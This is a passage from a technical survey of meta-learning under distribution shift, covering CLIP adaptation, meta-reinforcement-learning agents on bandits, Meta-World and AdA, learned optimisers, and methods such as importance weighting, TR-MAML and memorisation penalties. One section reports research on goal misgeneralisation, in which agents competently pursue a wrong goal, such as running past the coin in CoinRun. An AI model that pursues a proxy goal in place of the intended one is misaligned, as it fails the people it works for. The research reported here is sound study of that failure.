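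A distribution shift may not be the cause of these low scores, because a chest X-ray could be hard to classify from a few examples however a system was trained. CLIP's training distribution is also unknown, and images that differ greatly from miniImageNet may still resemble those CLIP learned from. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP correctly classified 62% of the support images of crops and satellite scenes, against 30% for skin lesions and 21% for X-rays. Using these figures to measure familiarity would be circular, as it would be with language models.

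Luo and colleagues use a more independent measure, how often the class names appear in ordinary language. They link the poor results of image-and-text models in specialised fields to the rarity of the class names there. However, classes with rare names can also be hard to tell apart.

Liu and colleagues found that the best way to adapt CLIP to a task depends on how well CLIP already performs on it. They compared two procedures on the same tasks. One gives more weight to the parts of an image that distinguish the classes and doubles the learning rate. The other fine-tunes without these changes and averages the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original CLIP's. With one image per class, the first procedure was 0.72 points better when CLIP had misclassified most of the support images, and 1.31 points worse otherwise.

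Their explanation resembles the earlier system with one learned number. If a share γ of the estimate for a class comes from CLIP and the rest from the support images, the expected squared error is

(1 − γ)² v + γ² δ²

Here v is the error from having few images, and δ is the size of CLIP's error about the class. The best γ is v/(v + δ²), so a system should rely on its pretraining when it is accurate or support images are scarce. The earlier system used the same weight on every task. Liu and colleagues instead choose between their two procedures for each task, based on CLIP's results on the support set.

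It is still unclear whether meta-training helps such models. Liu and colleagues' comparison doesn't resolve this, because the methods trained on miniImageNet start from a different pretrained network and CLIP also receives the class names. Luo and colleagues find that the choice of pretrained model matters most and that simply fine-tuning all the weights does about as well as many more elaborate methods. This is a reason to doubt that meta-training would add much, but it is not a direct test.

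Earlier comparisons conflict on whether meta-training helps more when the data are diverse. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025), a study of crop classification from satellite data, cites work by Miranda and colleagues in which ordinary pretraining generally beat MAML on datasets with little diversity, while MAML tended to win when diversity was high. In Meta-Dataset, the benefit of meta-training shrank when the training data became more varied. A direct test would continue training two copies of the same pretrained model on the same images, one with meta-training and the other as an ordinary classifier, and compare them on familiar and unfamiliar image collections.

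## Reinforcement-learning agents and learned optimisers on unfamiliar problems

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own support set, so the prior it acquired in meta-training affects what it learns about a new task. If that prior is wrong for the task, the agent may never collect the data that would correct it.

### How a wrong prior limits exploration

Suppose each task is a slot machine with two arms, and the agent gets ten pulls. The first arm always pays 1. The second pays 2 every time on some machines and nothing on the others, so one pull is enough to find out which kind of machine it is. If a share g of machines have a good second arm, an agent that tries it first earns on average

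20g + 9(1 − g)

because it still has nine pulls of the first arm left if the second turns out to be worthless. An agent that never tries it earns 10. Trying it therefore pays only if g is above 1/11, or about 9%.

If g is 5% in training, the best agent never pulls the second arm. If g is then 95% at test, that agent still earns 10 per machine, while one trained on the test machines would average 19.45. The agent trained at 5% uses all ten pulls on the first arm, so it learns nothing about the second. In the earlier coin example, ten flips were enough to overturn odds of 99 to 1 against the right coin, but the system saw those flips whatever it predicted.

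The shift gap here is zero because the agent earns 10 under both distributions. The failure appears only in the excess loss, which is 9.45 per machine. So an agent whose reward holds steady on new tasks has not necessarily adapted to them. Longer trials can increase this loss. In the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, the possible loss grows with the square of the number of pulls.

In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a small maze that gives a reward only at the goal, with ten episodes per task to find it. They measured how much the places an agent visited overlapped from one episode to the next. For TrMRL, an agent built on a transformer, the overlap was 1.000, so it covered the same ground every time and learned nothing new from the extra episodes. For the METTA agent, which keeps one memory within an episode and another across episodes, the overlap was 0.79.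 METTA covered 45% of the maze, against 33% for TrMRL, and needed 195 steps on average, against 373. The training budget was fixed and fairly short, so TrMRL might explore better with more training.

When an agent trains on data recorded from other agents, its support sets reflect those agents' behaviour. At test it adapts to data from its own behaviour, which can look quite different even on a task it trained on.

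### Agents that match the Bayesian ideal

The slot-machine agent above was ideal for its training machines. Mikulik and colleagues measured how close real networks come to that ideal. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction problems and four two-armed slot-machine problems, for all of which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. Each episode lasted 20 steps. On the prediction problems, they compared the network's probabilities with the ideal ones. On the slot machines, they compared total reward, because different ways of playing can be equally good. Over ten training runs per problem, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agents, and runs that behaved differently early in training ended up behaving alike.

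Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal computations of the trained agent and the ideal agent. On slot machines that either pay or don't, an ideal agent needs to track only the number of wins and losses for each arm. They trained one network to translate the trained agent's internal state into the ideal agent's, and another to do the reverse, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the trained agent to the ideal agent worked well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained agent stores more information than it needs. For example, an ideal predictor of coin flips is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a trained network may be in two different states.

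If this agreement held everywhere, the agents would apply the prior from P to tasks outside P, including when deciding what to explore. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that ideal Bayesian agents "act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known". Unfamiliarity alone doesn't make them more careful or more curious. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge, and tests these changes on simple decision problems.

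But, as with the transformers of Liu, Cai and colleagues, agreement on data from P doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. For the slot machines, the comparison of internal states even used sequences generated by the trained network. Mikulik and colleagues say that the main obstacle to using their method on more complex agents is generating test sequences that cover enough of what could happen. The Bayesian account therefore predicts one kind of failure outside P, but it doesn't rule out other kinds, or better generalisation than it predicts, as with the transformers that generalised beyond their cap of the sphere when the ideal predictor could not.

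### Robot arms and new kinds of task

For years, the usual test of a meta-trained agent was to make a simulated robot run at a new speed or in a new direction. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, argued that agents trained on such narrow sets of tasks cannot learn entirely new behaviour quickly. Their benchmark has 50 kinds of task for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door, pushing a block or placing an object on a shelf. In the easiest setting, ML1, only the positions of objects and goals change. In ML10, the agent trains on ten kinds of task and is tested on five others, while in ML45 it trains on 45 and is tested on the remaining five. In an ML10 example from *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the agent learns to close a drawer in training and has to open one at test.

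Positions vary within every kind of task. If they were fixed, an agent could learn that whatever stands in a certain spot is a door.

Yu and colleagues make the usual assumption that training and test tasks come from one distribution. But people chose the ten training kinds by hand, and even if we defend the assumption by imagining a larger pool of tasks, as with the image classes, ten is a tiny sample of it. With only five test kinds, each contributes 20 percentage points to the success rate, so one drawer task can change the score substantially.

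The seven algorithms in the original study struggled to learn even ten kinds of task at once, so an agent might score poorly on the held-out kinds simply because it had never mastered the training ones.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that the benchmark's reward functions had changed at some point without documentation, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. The maximum reward for picking up and placing an object was about 1,200 in the old version and is 10 in the new one. One multi-task algorithm that does not use meta-learning succeeded 61.4% of the time with the old rewards and 83.2% with the new. Among meta-learners, MAML did about equally well with both. RL² did far worse with the old rewards, probably because its network takes the raw reward as an input. With the new rewards, there was no statistically significant difference between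 MAML and RL². MAML's performance also hardly changed with the size of the task set, which suggests that adding a few dozen more kinds of task may not be enough to close the generalisation gap.

Papers also differ in whether the agent can see the goal's position, and this matters at least as much as the first difference. McLean and colleagues hide the position from meta-learning agents, while Najar and colleagues show it in ML10 and ML45 and hide it only in ML1. An agent that can see the goal only needs to work out what kind of task it has.

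With visible goals, METTA succeeded on more than half of its attempts at the held-out kinds of task, up to about 40 points ahead of other methods. Najar and colleagues credit its ability to update its memory at test time, but their own experiments don't support this for ML10. When they switched off the updates within episodes and kept the memory across episodes, success on ML10 barely changed, while it fell sharply in the maze and in a pushing task with a hidden goal. The result is still good, but it seems to reflect behaviour that already works on related tasks more than fast learning of new ones.

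*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large gap for agents that learn from recordings. One network turns recent experience into ten numbers that describe the task. It trains by predicting several steps ahead, so that the numbers capture how the task works. On ML10, the agent succeeded in 83.5% of attempts at the kinds of task used in training and 15.0% at held-out kinds. On ML45, the figures were 58.7% and 24.0%.

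The gap in success rates is 68.5 points on ML10 and 34.7 on ML45. About three quarters of this reduction comes from lower success on the kinds of task used in training. An older method in the same comparison had a gap of only 12.4 points on ML45, with success rates of 30.7% in training and 18.3% at test, but its smaller gap is not a reason to prefer it.

Nakhaei and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each of the 50 kinds and tested it with new positions, which gives a rough measure of each kind's difficulty. The ten training kinds of ML10 average 56% in that test, and so do the five held-out kinds. Difficulty therefore explains little of the fall from 83.5% to 15.0%. ML45 holds out five different kinds, so its higher test score isn't a controlled comparison with ML10. However, agents trained separately on those kinds average 47%, so the kinds don't look easier.

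### Between the training values and beyond them

The same study includes tasks that differ only in one or two numbers, such as a target speed or the length of a robot's body. Nakhaei and colleagues trained each agent on 20 tasks, then tested it on ten new tasks from the training range and ten from outside it. For three robots, the outside values fell in gaps between the training values. The simulated cheetah, for instance, trained at target speeds between 6 and 10 in either direction and between −2 and 2, and was tested at the speeds in between. For most of the others, the outside values were beyond the ends of the training range. The table gives average rewards for their method when it had no earlier data from the test task.

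| Task | Test values | Reward inside the training range | Reward outside it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | Between | 706 | 756 | +7% |
| Finger, speed | Between | 943 | 948 | +1% |
| Walker, speed | Between | 786 | 773 | −2% |
| Cheetah, length and speed | Beyond | 935 | 866 | −7% |
| Finger, length and speed | Beyond | 972 | 887 | −9% |
| Walker, length and speed | Beyond | 937 | 788 | −16% |
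| Walker, friction | Beyond | 578 | 474 | −18% |
| Hopper, mass | Beyond | 566 | 583 | +3% |
| Ant, direction | Labelled as beyond | 756 | 411 | −46% |

The agent did almost as well on tasks with values between those used in training as on the training tasks, but it usually did worse on tasks with values outside that range. The one exception was the hopper, which did no worse with a body lighter or heavier than any in training.

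The ant's drop is the most dramatic in the table, but it probably isn't due to extrapolation. Its training directions run from −π to π and so cover the full circle. The test angles, from π to 1.5π and from −1.5π to −π, repeat the half of that circle behind the ant. If the angle matters only as a direction, P covers Q and the covariance formula applies. The drop would then mean that the ant does worse going backwards. This would explain the whole drop only if the forward directions average about 1,100, which is uncertain. Some of the drop could also come from gaps between the training directions, since there are only 20.

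Differences in task difficulty also complicate the other rows. The cheetah speeds held out of training are moderate and may be easier to reach than the fastest training speeds, so a gap near zero could hide some failure to generalise. A second set of agents trained on the test speeds would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

To find the source of the errors, Nakhaei and colleagues trained extra networks that received the true identity of the task, and compared these networks' predictions with those of the agent's own model. In most cases, the largest error came from identifying the task, and errors in modelling the task once it was known were smaller. This fits the argument about exploration, though they measured the errors during training.

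### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind trained an agent called AdA on far more than 10 or 45 kinds of task, using a generated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*). Hoppmann and Scholz treat AdA as the landmark that earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning led to. Each task has a goal, a landscape and a set of rules, for example that a yellow sphere and a black cube turn into something else when they touch. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. Like an RL² agent, it gets several attempts at each task, here called trials, and keeps its memory between them.

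The main test used 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution, so it measures R_P. The team divided each score by that of a copy of the agent trained further on the test tasks. This roughly corrects for difficulty, so a low ratio means the agent fell short of what a similar agent could do. With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. It kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training.

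The evaluation also included thirty more tasks made by hand, which people played too. AdA and the human players improved at a similar pace over the trials. In one task that people could solve and AdA couldn't, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. The generator can produce such situations, but very rarely. This is another shift in frequency, where P covers the task in principle but the agent has had almost no practice at it. It is hard to say how much the other 29 tasks differed from ordinary training tasks, which used the same objects and the same language of rules.

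Agents trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion scored higher than agents trained on tasks from a pool of 200 million. The difference was greater for the larger of two networks, which suggests that large networks overfit even to 200 million tasks. AdA also did better when it trained mainly on tasks at the edge of its ability than when it sampled training tasks uniformly. Training on a different distribution from the test distribution thus improved test results, much as in the solvable models with few training tasks.

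### Rules for learning

These agents all learn how to behave on a task, but one can instead meta-learn the rule by which a new agent trains. Here θ is the update rule, and the inner loop is an entire training run that starts with an untrained network. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a method that learns a complete rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

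Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a learned rule, Disco57, on a much larger scale in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*). Agents trained with it averaged 13.86 on Atari video games, where 1 is a human player's level and the average excludes the best and worst quarters of the scores. This beat every earlier hand-designed rule in the comparison, but on familiar tasks, since the rule was developed on Atari games. It also worked on three benchmarks that were not used to discover it, ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack. According to the project's website, *disco rl*, the rule makes agents predict things such as upcoming large rewards and how varied their own future actions will be. Neither is specific to Atari, which may be part of why the rule transfers.

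A second version, Disco103, came from a larger and more varied set of environments and performed even better, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of number and variety. Readers can't calculate a shift gap from these results because the benchmarks score agents on different scales. They can still check whether the rule beats hand-designed rules on unseen games, which is more useful for choosing an algorithm.

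Learned optimisers apply the same idea to neural-network training in general. Instead of using gradient descent's fixed step size, a learned optimiser uses a small network to compute each weight's update from the weight's gradient and its recent history. Each task is a training problem with its own network and data, and the obvious way to leave P is to train a larger network or train for longer.

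VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was the most ambitious learned optimiser of its time. Its meta-training took about 4,000 months of computing on Google's specialised chips. Metz and colleagues reported that it needed no tuning and did well on a wide range of problems, but that it became unreliable on networks above roughly 500 million parameters, on runs longer than about 200,000 steps, and in reinforcement learning. Rezk and colleagues (2023) tested it independently on ordinary problems and found that it did have a setting that needed tuning and was no faster than standard optimisers.

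Network size causes trouble because a unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an optimiser shifts every weight by the same small amount in the direction that raises the output, the output of a unit with 1,024 inputs changes eight times as much as that of a unit with 128. A step size that suited the networks in meta-training is then much too large for wider ones. In *μLO* (2024), Thérien, Joseph and colleagues rescaled the learned updates according to the network's width, so that a step has a similar effect at any width. With the same amount of computation for meta-training, their optimisers performed much better on wider networks than versions without the rescaling. They also did better on networks five times as deep as those in meta-training and on runs 25 times as long, though the effect of width does not explain these two improvements.

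### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Reward alone is not enough to tell why an agent does badly on a new task. The agent may have failed to work out the task, or it may have skilfully pursued a different goal. For example, if the goal in a maze was always in the same corner during training but is elsewhere at test time, an agent that wanders aimlessly and one that walks straight to the old corner can both earn nothing.

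Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their best-known experiment, the agent plays CoinRun, a platform game that rewards it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters as well as before, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another experiment, they trained an agent in a maze where the reward was always a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to that corner.

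The reward function was correct in both games, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour one over the other. The three regression rules that agreed on all the training inputs were ambiguous in the same way. Varying the coin's position in a small share of training levels made the mistake much less common.

These agents were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on many generated levels, not meta-learned, so they had no inner loop to revise their goal when the reward was missing. A meta-learned agent could in principle do this, but only if its training tasks had rewarded such revisions. An agent that has always found the reward in the corner has no reason to look elsewhere, like the agent that never pulls the second arm.

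*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example closer to meta-learning, in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. The agent trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and received penalties. It was still adapting to each new episode, but it did so by following its partner, which in training had always meant following the correct order.

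*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) also tested agents in generated grid worlds. Standard training on randomly drawn levels produced agents with the wrong goal. Methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward were more robust, though not in every case.

The reward alone is not enough to distinguish the two failures. Langosco and colleagues could distinguish them because they knew which other goal to look for and could count how often the agent reached the end of the level without the coin. Benchmarks such as Meta-World report only whether the agent succeeded, so an arm that fails to open a drawer would have a success rate of zero whether it was pushing at random or competently closing the drawer.

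## Trials of methods to reduce the gap

Ordinary meta-training minimises the loss under the meta-training distribution P. To do better under the meta-test distribution Q, designers need some information about Q, and methods differ mainly in how much they assume about it. The most demanding methods need sample tasks from Q.

### Weighting the training tasks

If P covers Q, designers who know the ratio r = q/p for each task can train on the weighted loss used to derive the covariance formula. For any fixed θ it is an unbiased estimate of R_Q, meaning that it is right on average, because the factors p(τ) cancel:

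E_P[r L] = Σ p(τ) × (q(τ)/p(τ)) × L(θ, τ) = Σ q(τ) L(θ, τ) = R_Q(θ)

An unbiased estimate can still be very inaccurate. In the two-task example, the loss is 0.1 on task A and 0.5 on task B, and B's share rises from 10% in training to 50% at test. Each A contributes 0.556 × 0.1 = 0.056 to the weighted average, and each B contributes 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The mean is 0.30, the correct test loss, but the standard deviation of one task's contribution is 0.73, compared with 0.20 for tasks drawn directly from Q. The weighted estimate therefore needs about 13 times as many tasks for the same precision. If B made up only 1% of the training tasks, 82% of training sets of twenty tasks would contain no B, and the estimate would then be 0.05.

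Weighted tasks become much less informative when the shift is large. For the system with one learned number, moving the task mean from 0 to 3 gives weights whose average square is e⁹, or about 8,100. By a common rule of thumb, 8,100 weighted tasks from P give an estimate about as precise as one task from Q.

In practice designers must also estimate the ratio. *Meta-Learning under Task Shift* (Sun, Tanaka and Iwata, 2024) estimates it from unlabelled data for a sample of Q's tasks. The paper's method, Importance Weighted Meta-Learning (IWML), first trains a network on the tasks from P to turn images into features. It then measures the distance between two tasks by comparing the features of their images. A training task gets a high estimate of q if it lies close to many of the sample tasks from Q, and a high estimate of p if it lies close to many other training tasks. The ratio of q to p is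 the task's weight in a second round of meta-training.

To test IWML, Sun and colleagues split the classes in each of two datasets, miniImageNet and the handwriting collection Omniglot, into two clusters of similar classes. They trained mostly on the first cluster, with a few classes from the second, and tested on other classes from the second. For tieredImageNet they kept the usual split by category. The unlabelled images came from 30 tasks whose classes did not appear in the test tasks. The table gives accuracy with one support image per class.

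| Method | miniImageNet, 5 classes | Omniglot, 20 classes | tieredImageNet, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 30.4% | 72.1% | 31.3% |
| MAML with generated extra tasks | 28.8% | 72.7% | 32.8% |
| Prototypical networks | 31.0% | 68.9% | 32.9% |
| Prototypical networks with an earlier weighting method | 31.7% | 69.3% | 33.6% |
| Prototypical networks with IWML | 34.4% | 92.9% | 38.3% |

The gain on Omniglot is very large. On miniImageNet it is about the size of the standard error, although it grows to 7 points with three support images. Generating extra tasks, a method designed for when P and Q are equal, hardly helped under these shifts. The generated tasks resemble the training tasks, so they add little information about Q.

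The proof that the weighted loss is unbiased doesn't quite apply to these trials, because no test class appears in training and the exact ratio q/p is therefore zero for every training task. IWML gets usable weights because its estimates spread each task's probability over similar tasks. In one miniImageNet example, where the test task contained animals and insects, a training task with many animals had a weight of 1.32 and one with fewer had 0.82. The trials therefore support the looser idea that it helps to emphasise training tasks that resemble the test tasks.

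IWML also can't detect every kind of shift from unlabelled data. All the sine-wave tasks draw their inputs from the same range, whatever the amplitude, so IWML would give every wave the same weight. Sun and colleagues add that accuracy will fall if the unlabelled tasks come from a different distribution than the test tasks, and that the weights may be impossible to calculate where p is close to zero.

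### Mixing tasks from P and Q

If designers have labelled tasks from Q, they can include them in training. Jose and colleagues weight the loss on tasks from P by w and the loss on tasks from Q by 1 − w. The best w depends partly on how many tasks come from each distribution.

Suppose θ is a single constant, each task is a number with variance 1 around its distribution's mean, and the loss is the squared distance between θ and that number. The means of P and Q differ by 0.5, and the training set has 100 tasks from P and five from Q. Training on P alone gives an expected excess loss under Q of 0.26, and training on Q alone gives 0.20. The best mixture puts a weight of w = 0.43 on P and gives 0.11. If the training set has 100 tasks from Q instead of five, the best w falls to 0.04.

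Jose and colleagues found the same pattern in their coin problem. With 23 training tasks, about nine of them from P, the best w generally lay between 0 and 1. Their upper bound on the excess loss also predicted the best w accurately, so a bound can help in choosing a setting even when it is too high to predict the loss.

They also compared two ways of using the mixed loss. Empirical Meta-Risk Minimization (EMRM) picks the θ with the lowest mixed loss. Information Meta-Risk Minimization (IMRM) starts with a prior over θ and gives each value a probability proportional to

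prior(θ) × exp( −(Nn/(N + n)) × mixed loss )

for N tasks with n examples each. (The mixed loss here includes a penalty on how far the parameters after adaptation depart from a prior of their own.) One version of IMRM uses the most probable θ and another draws θ at random from these probabilities. With many tasks and examples the data outweigh the prior, and IMRM gives the same answer as EMRM.

EMRM had the lower training loss, as it must, but IMRM had the lower loss on test coins when there were few tasks and few flips. Here θ is the value towards which the system pulls its estimate of each coin. The best θ, calculated from Jose and colleagues' formula for the test loss, is 0.420 for the test coins and about 0.02 for the training coins. The mean of IMRM's prior was 0.419, almost exactly the best value for the test coins, so a less fortunate choice of prior could have removed or reversed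 IMRM's advantage.

### Training for the hardest tasks

Often designers have no tasks from Q but have some idea of which tasks it might favour. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, prepare for any change in frequency by minimising the loss on the worst training task:

min over θ of maxᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

Minimising the loss on the worst task is the same as minimising the largest possible weighted average of the losses, because that average is largest when all the weight is on the worst task. The TR-MAML algorithm starts with equal weights. At each step it draws a few tasks, adapts to them, and changes θ to reduce their weighted loss. It also raises each task's weight in proportion to its loss, so that tasks that remain difficult have more influence on training, and then adjusts the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

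The worst task may be very rare, or so difficult that no θ does well on it. A less extreme option is to minimise the average loss over the worst share c of tasks. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, write this as

min over θ and ξ of ξ + (1/c) E_P[ max(L(θ, τ) − ξ, 0) ]

The best ξ is the loss threshold that separates the worst fraction c of tasks from the rest, and the expression then equals the average loss of those worst tasks. Setting c to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it close to 0 gives worst-case training. At each step, the algorithm adapts to a batch of tasks, estimates the threshold from their losses, and updates θ using only the tasks whose losses are above it. A follow-up, *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024), analyses how this procedure converges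 and leaves the amount of computation it needs as an open problem. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) applies the same objective to learning models of dynamical systems from data.

We can calculate the benefits and drawbacks exactly for the system with one learned number, a, which it multiplies by a single noisy measurement. P has mean 0 and variance 1. The system's loss is higher on tasks whose numbers are further from zero, so emphasising difficult tasks raises a.

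| Training minimises the loss on | a | Loss under P | Q: mean 3, variance 1 | Q: mean 0, variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.28 |
| The worst half | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.43 |
| The worst tenth | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| The worst task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Worst-case training eliminates the shift gap but doubles the loss under P. Training on the worst tenth gives almost the same loss on the tasks with mean 3, with a smaller increase in the loss under P. When the shift is towards easy tasks, as in the last column, all these methods make the system worse.

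Collins and colleagues grouped similar tasks by sorting sine waves into 490 narrow bands of amplitude. They trained on 95 bands of small waves and five bands of large ones, then tested on all 490. With five points per wave, TR-MAML's error on the worst band was 2.82, against 3.89 for MAML, and its average error was 1.09, against 1.02. With ten points, TR-MAML's worst-band error was 1.68, against 2.57 for MAML, and its average error was 0.77, against 0.66.

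About 80% of the test bands lay in the range of amplitudes left out of training. Collins and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these bands, because it applies only to mixtures of the training groups, and no mixture of small and large waves contains a wave of amplitude 3. The worst-band errors don't show whether TR-MAML did better on the unfamiliar waves or only on the large waves that both methods had trained on.

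In a second trial, each group was an alphabet, and the task was to tell apart 20 of its characters after seeing one example of each.

| Method | Training alphabets, average by training frequency | Training alphabets, worst | New alphabets, equal average | New alphabets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 99.2% | 33.9% | 67.6% | 49.7% |
| TR-MAML | 92.2% | 82.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |

Here TR-MAML was better on new alphabets even on average, but the two methods differed in how they sampled alphabets as well as in their objective. MAML drew alphabets in proportion to the number of groups of 20 characters they contain, while TR-MAML drew them equally. An alphabet of 40 characters contains about 2.6 million times as many such groups as one of 25, so MAML hardly trained on the smaller alphabets. Drawing alphabets equally, without the worst-case objective, might have produced much of the gain.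 With five characters per task, MAML's sampling is far less uneven, and TR-MAML's average advantage on new alphabets disappeared (93.1% against 93.5%), though it still did 2.8 points better on the worst alphabet.

### Tasks proposed by an adversary

Instead of reweighting a fixed set of training tasks, designers can train a second network to produce difficult ones. In Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, this adversary controls the distribution of a few numbers that define each task, such as a wave's amplitude and phase. The objective is

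min over θ of max over φ of E_{τ∼P_φ}[ L(θ, τ) ], with D(P‖P_φ) ≤ δ

where φ is the adversary's parameters and P_φ the task distribution it produces. Training alternates between two steps. The meta-learner adapts to tasks from P_φ and changes θ to lower the loss, then the adversary changes φ to raise it. The limit on the KL divergence D stops the adversary from concentrating on a handful of extreme tasks or dropping any part of P altogether.

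The team compared this method, AR-MAML, with the others on sine waves and on predicting the motion of pendulums with different masses and lengths. The table gives mean squared errors for a uniform P.

| Training | Waves from P | Worst half of these | Adversary's waves | Pendulums from P | Worst half of these | Adversary's pendulums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.672 |
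| Worst-case | 0.539 | 0.868 | 0.548 | 0.694 | 0.780 | 0.724 |
| Tail average | 0.479 | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.634 | 0.744 | 0.669 |
| Adversarial | 0.459 | 0.782 | 0.405 | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.660 |

AR-MAML's largest advantage is on the adversary's waves, but this is weak evidence of robustness. By the end of training, AR-MAML had trained on the adversary's distribution, so only the other methods face a shift. The shift is also mild, since MAML's error on these waves is 2% higher than on waves from P.

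AR-MAML had a lower average error than MAML on P in all six prediction experiments, which also included a two-part pendulum and a normally distributed P. This is surprising because MAML's objective is the average loss under P, so a fully optimised MAML could not do worse on that measure. Probably neither system was fully optimised, and practice on difficult tasks made better use of limited training. If so, some of the benefit is unrelated to a change of distribution.

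Wang and colleagues also added a little random noise to the outputs in the sine waves' support sets, a disturbance that none of the methods was designed for. On waves from P, the noise severely harmed both tail-average and adversarial training, but their errors stayed below those of the other methods. This is encouraging, though the noise changes only the quality of the data, and the tasks are still sine waves. The adversary can't produce a new kind of function either, because it controls only amplitude and phase. Adversarial training would also be hard to apply to tasks with no short numerical description, such as telling apart two species in photographs.

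### Systems that ignore their support sets

These methods all change which training tasks matter most, but that helps little if the system never learns to adapt. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen. Suppose each task is to judge how far an object in a picture has turned from its reference position. Every object has its own reference position, which the support set reveals. With only 50 objects in training, a network can instead memorise their reference positions, recognise the object in the query image, and answer without the support set. It then cannot handle a new object.

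Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as zero mutual information between the prediction and the support set, given the query input and θ. In their experiments, networks that memorised had a lower training error than networks that adapted, so the training loss favoured the wrong solution.

Image benchmarks usually avoid the problem by shuffling the labels. If a class is number 3 in one task and number 5 in the next, the model can only get the right number from the support set. Shuffling isn't possible when the labels have a fixed meaning. For example, a system that recommends medicines from a patient's symptoms and history can't be trained on randomly assigned medicines, so it could learn to recognise its training patients and ignore a new patient's history.

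The remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

average query loss + β D( q(θ) ‖ standard normal distribution )

Each penalised weight becomes a random quantity with a learned mean and variance, described by q(θ). Storing precise information in a weight requires a small variance, which raises the penalty. The penalty applies only to weights that stay fixed during adaptation, so it discourages the network from storing facts about individual training objects in those weights, but not from extracting information from the support set. The network still memorises if β is too small, and can't store enough to do the task if β is too large. Another version penalises the information in the network's internal signals, but it sometimes failed, possibly because the network could pass the finished answer through while incurring only a small penalty.

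| Test | MAML | MAML with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Object rotation, squared error | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Omniglot with fixed labels, 20 classes, one image each | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| miniImageNet with fixed labels, 5 classes, one image each | 26.3% | 43.6% |

Without the penalty, MAML did little better than guessing on the two image benchmarks. On miniImageNet, choosing the most similar support image gives 41.1%, so the penalty mostly corrected MAML's failure. Ordinary regularisation helped much less. For a different meta-learning method on the rotation problem, weight decay reduced the error from 8.48 to 6.86, while the new penalty reduced it to 2.89. On Omniglot with the usual shuffled labels, a small β slightly improved MAML, so the penalty seems to do little harm there. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, propose another regulariser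 for the same problem.

In the rotation test, the new objects came from the same pool as the training objects, so the penalty mainly reduced a sampling gap. One of Yin and colleagues' sine-wave experiments includes a real shift. During training, an extra input gave the wave's amplitude, but at test this input was random. With the penalty on the weights, MAML's error fell from 0.46 to 0.16 in one setting and from 0.13 to 0.06 in the other. An ideal predictor for P would have relied on the extra input and failed. The method doesn't require tasks from Q or advance knowledge of which input will become unreliable, but designers still need held-out tasks to choose β.

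### Guarantees for a range of test distributions

A designer who can't improve a system further may still want to know how badly it could do. In *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2025) calculate an upper limit on this, called a certificate, for every Q within a chosen distance of P. They study federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each device has its own data distribution, which corresponds to a task, and the designer wants to know how a model tested on one network of devices will perform on another.

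Each of K devices reports the model's average loss on its data, L_k. The certificate then comes from finding the worst plausible set of weights:

max over r of (1/K) Σ r_k L_k, with every r_k ≥ 0, average r_k = 1 and average f(r_k) ≤ ε

The weight r_k stands for the unknown ratio q/p, and the function f sets the distance measure. The full theorem slightly loosens the constraints and adds a margin for sampling error. This margin shrinks as the number of devices and the amount of data on each grow.

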